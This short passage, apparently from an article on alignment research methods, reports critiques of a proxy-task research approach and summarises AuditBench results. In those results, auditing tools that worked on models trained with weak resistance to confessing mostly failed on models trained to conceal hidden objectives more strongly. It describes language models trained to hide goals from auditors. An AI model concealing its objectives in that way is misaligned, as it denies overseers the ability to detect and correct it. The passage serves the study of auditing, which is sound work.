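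One commenter on the original post objected to the new approach, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that a demand for practical results would have discouraged Newton or Darwin. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly agrees with the approach, raises a more pressing problem for overseers. It argues that Nanda and colleagues never explain how researchers would notice if a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

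AuditBench shows how easily this could happen. Most of the tools were useful on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers who had tested only the first kind would have recommended tools that fail on the second. Nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.
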